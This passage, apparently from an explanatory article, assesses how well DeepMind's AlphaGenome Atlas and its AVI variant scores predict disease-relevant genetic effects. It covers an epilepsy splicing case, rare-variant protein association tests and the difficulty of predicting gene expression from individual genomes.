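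Another experiment began with a patient who had an unsolved case of severe epilepsy. Researchers at the Broad Institute used AVI to rank the patient's variants and found one in *DNM1*, a gene strongly linked to the disease. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a false splice site, which lengthens the protein. The team then tested 796 variants in the same stretch of DNA in five cell lines. Switzerland Omics reports an auPRC of 0.943 for AlphaGenome's splicing score, 0.940 for SpliceAI and 0.939 for Pangolin.

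The experiment confirmed the prediction, but the older tools did almost as well on this stretch of DNA. AVI's advantage in this patient's case was probably convenience. The tool ranks coding and non-coding variants on one scale, so the researchers didn't have to suspect splicing in advance.

### Finding rare variants that matter in a population

The Atlas may be most useful in studies of rare variants. A variant that only three people in a study carry can't produce a convincing association alone, so researchers group the rare variants near a gene and test them together. This is difficult because most of the variants in a group have no effect.

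Suppose 1,000 people carry a rare variant near a gene, but only ten have one that lowers the level of a protein, by 1.7 standard deviations. Averaged over all 1,000 carriers, the drop is 0.017 standard deviations, about half the standard error, so a study would miss it. If a score could pick out just those ten, their average drop would be more than five standard errors.

Gareth Hawkes at the University of Exeter tried this with the levels of 2,028 proteins in the blood of up to 54,189 UK Biobank participants. Testing the 526 rare variants upstream of the gene *PLA2G7* together gave a p-value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which wasn't low enough for a study with so many tests. Keeping only those in AVI's top 1% left four variants and lowered the p-value to 1.7 × 10⁻¹³. An older score, JARVIS, would also have helped, leaving 33 variants and a p-value of 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹.

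Across the whole study, filtering existing data with the Atlas increased the number of independent non-coding associations by 22%. This result is better evidence than ClinVar because the protein levels don't depend on anyone's opinion of the variants. However, Google DeepMind lists Hawkes among the contributors to the Atlas, so this isn't an independent test.

An association also doesn't confirm the predicted mechanism, as Switzerland Omics points out. The four *PLA2G7* variants clearly include some that lower the protein, but AVI could have selected them based on conservation rather than AlphaGenome's predictions. Measuring AlphaGenome's contribution would require comparing AVI with a version trained without the ten AlphaGenome features.

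### What outside experts advise

Most outside commentators treat the Atlas as a way to choose what to study next. According to Agentpedia, Martin Kircher, whose group produced the reporter data for CAGI5, told Nature that the Atlas won't replace experiments or the assessment of individual cases. In *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases*, Randolph and Hall describe the Atlas as far less accurate than DeepMind's database of protein structures, and quote the psychiatric geneticist Jonathan Sebat, who expects the Atlas to save his laboratory a lot of computing. Google DeepMind states that AlphaGenome has not been validated for clinical use.

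Dutta and colleagues point out that people can easily mistake a resource's predictions for evidence. They looked up rs6983267 in the Atlas and compared four transcription factors. AlphaGenome predicted the largest change for FOXA1, and data from 15 ChIP-seq experiments show that FOXA1 does bind one allele more than the other. Their own model had missed this difference. AlphaGenome also predicted a change for SP1, but there were no experimental data on SP1 binding at this variant. The two predictions look alike in the Atlas, although only the one for FOXA1 has independent support.

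A larger test, planned in advance, would convince Switzerland Omics. Researchers would choose variants of unknown significance, record the predicted direction and size of each effect, and then check the predictions by making the changes in suitable cells. This is the right test, and a group with a few hundred edited variants could do it. It should include low-scoring variants, because testing only high-scoring ones would show how often AVI raises false alarms but not how many effects it misses.

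### Predicting expression from a person's genome

The Atlas scores each variant separately, against the reference genome. A person has millions of variants at once, across two copies of each chromosome. Personal genome prediction tests whether a model can handle these combinations. Researchers give the model each person's DNA sequence around a gene, predict the gene's expression and check whether people with higher predictions have higher measured expression.

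This is much harder than ranking genes. Two genes may differ a thousandfold in expression, while two people usually differ far less in the same gene, and part of that difference comes from age, health and how the laboratory handled the sample. The correct direction is also essential. In this made-up example, one common variant controls a gene:

| Copies of the variant | Measured expression | Prediction, right direction | Prediction, wrong direction |
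|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | 8 |

The correlation across people is 1 if the model predicts the right direction, even though the predicted effect is too small, and −1 if it predicts the wrong direction. If every gene worked like this and a model got the direction right for three-quarters of them, its average correlation would be 0.5, and it would rank people in exactly the reverse order for the remaining quarter.

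In 2023, two groups tested whether models could predict differences in gene expression between people from their genomes. Sasse and colleagues used the genomes and gene expression of 839 people, and Huang and colleagues tested four models, including Enformer. Both groups found that the models explained little of the variation between people and often got the direction of an effect wrong. This surprised many in the field, because the same models predicted differences in expression between genes well.

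Laub, Armand and colleagues (2025), in *GenVarFormer*, found much the same with Borzoi in cancer. For each gene, they calculated the correlation between predicted and measured expression across 864 breast cancer samples. Borzoi's average was 0.0043. Predicting the average expression for each breast cancer subtype gave 0.075, and their own model, trained on breast tumours, reached 0.219.

That test is harder than one on inherited variants. Tumours have only about six new mutations per million DNA letters, so Borzoi's input would contain about three on average, and most of those probably have no effect. Even a perfect model with that input couldn't explain much of the variation. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well Borzoi would handle common variants in healthy tissue.

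Avsec and colleagues had not benchmarked AlphaGenome on personal genomes when the Nature paper appeared. AlphaGenome predicts the direction of eQTL effects better than Borzoi, which should reduce the number of genes with negative correlations in such a benchmark. But when several variants affect the same gene, the relative sizes of their effects also matter, and AlphaGenome's predicted sizes barely correlate with the measured ones in GTEx.

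The training data don't link differences between people's DNA to differences in their gene expression. For each GTEx tissue, the team averaged the RNA-seq signal over all the donors and paired it with the reference sequence. If half the donors' chromosomes have an allele that doubles a gene's expression, the model is trained to predict the average of the two alleles' expression levels from a sequence that contains only one of the alleles.

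Several groups have tried to fix this by training models on people's genomes together with their gene expression. Laub and colleagues report that computing demands had limited these models to inputs of 49 kb, and that none had been shown to work on genes outside its training data. A simple regression on common variants can already predict expression for a gene that has been measured in enough people, so a sequence model would be most valuable for the genes, tissues and rare variants without such data. A fair test of AlphaGenome would therefore compare it with that regression, then check whether it can also rank people who carry rare variants by expression.
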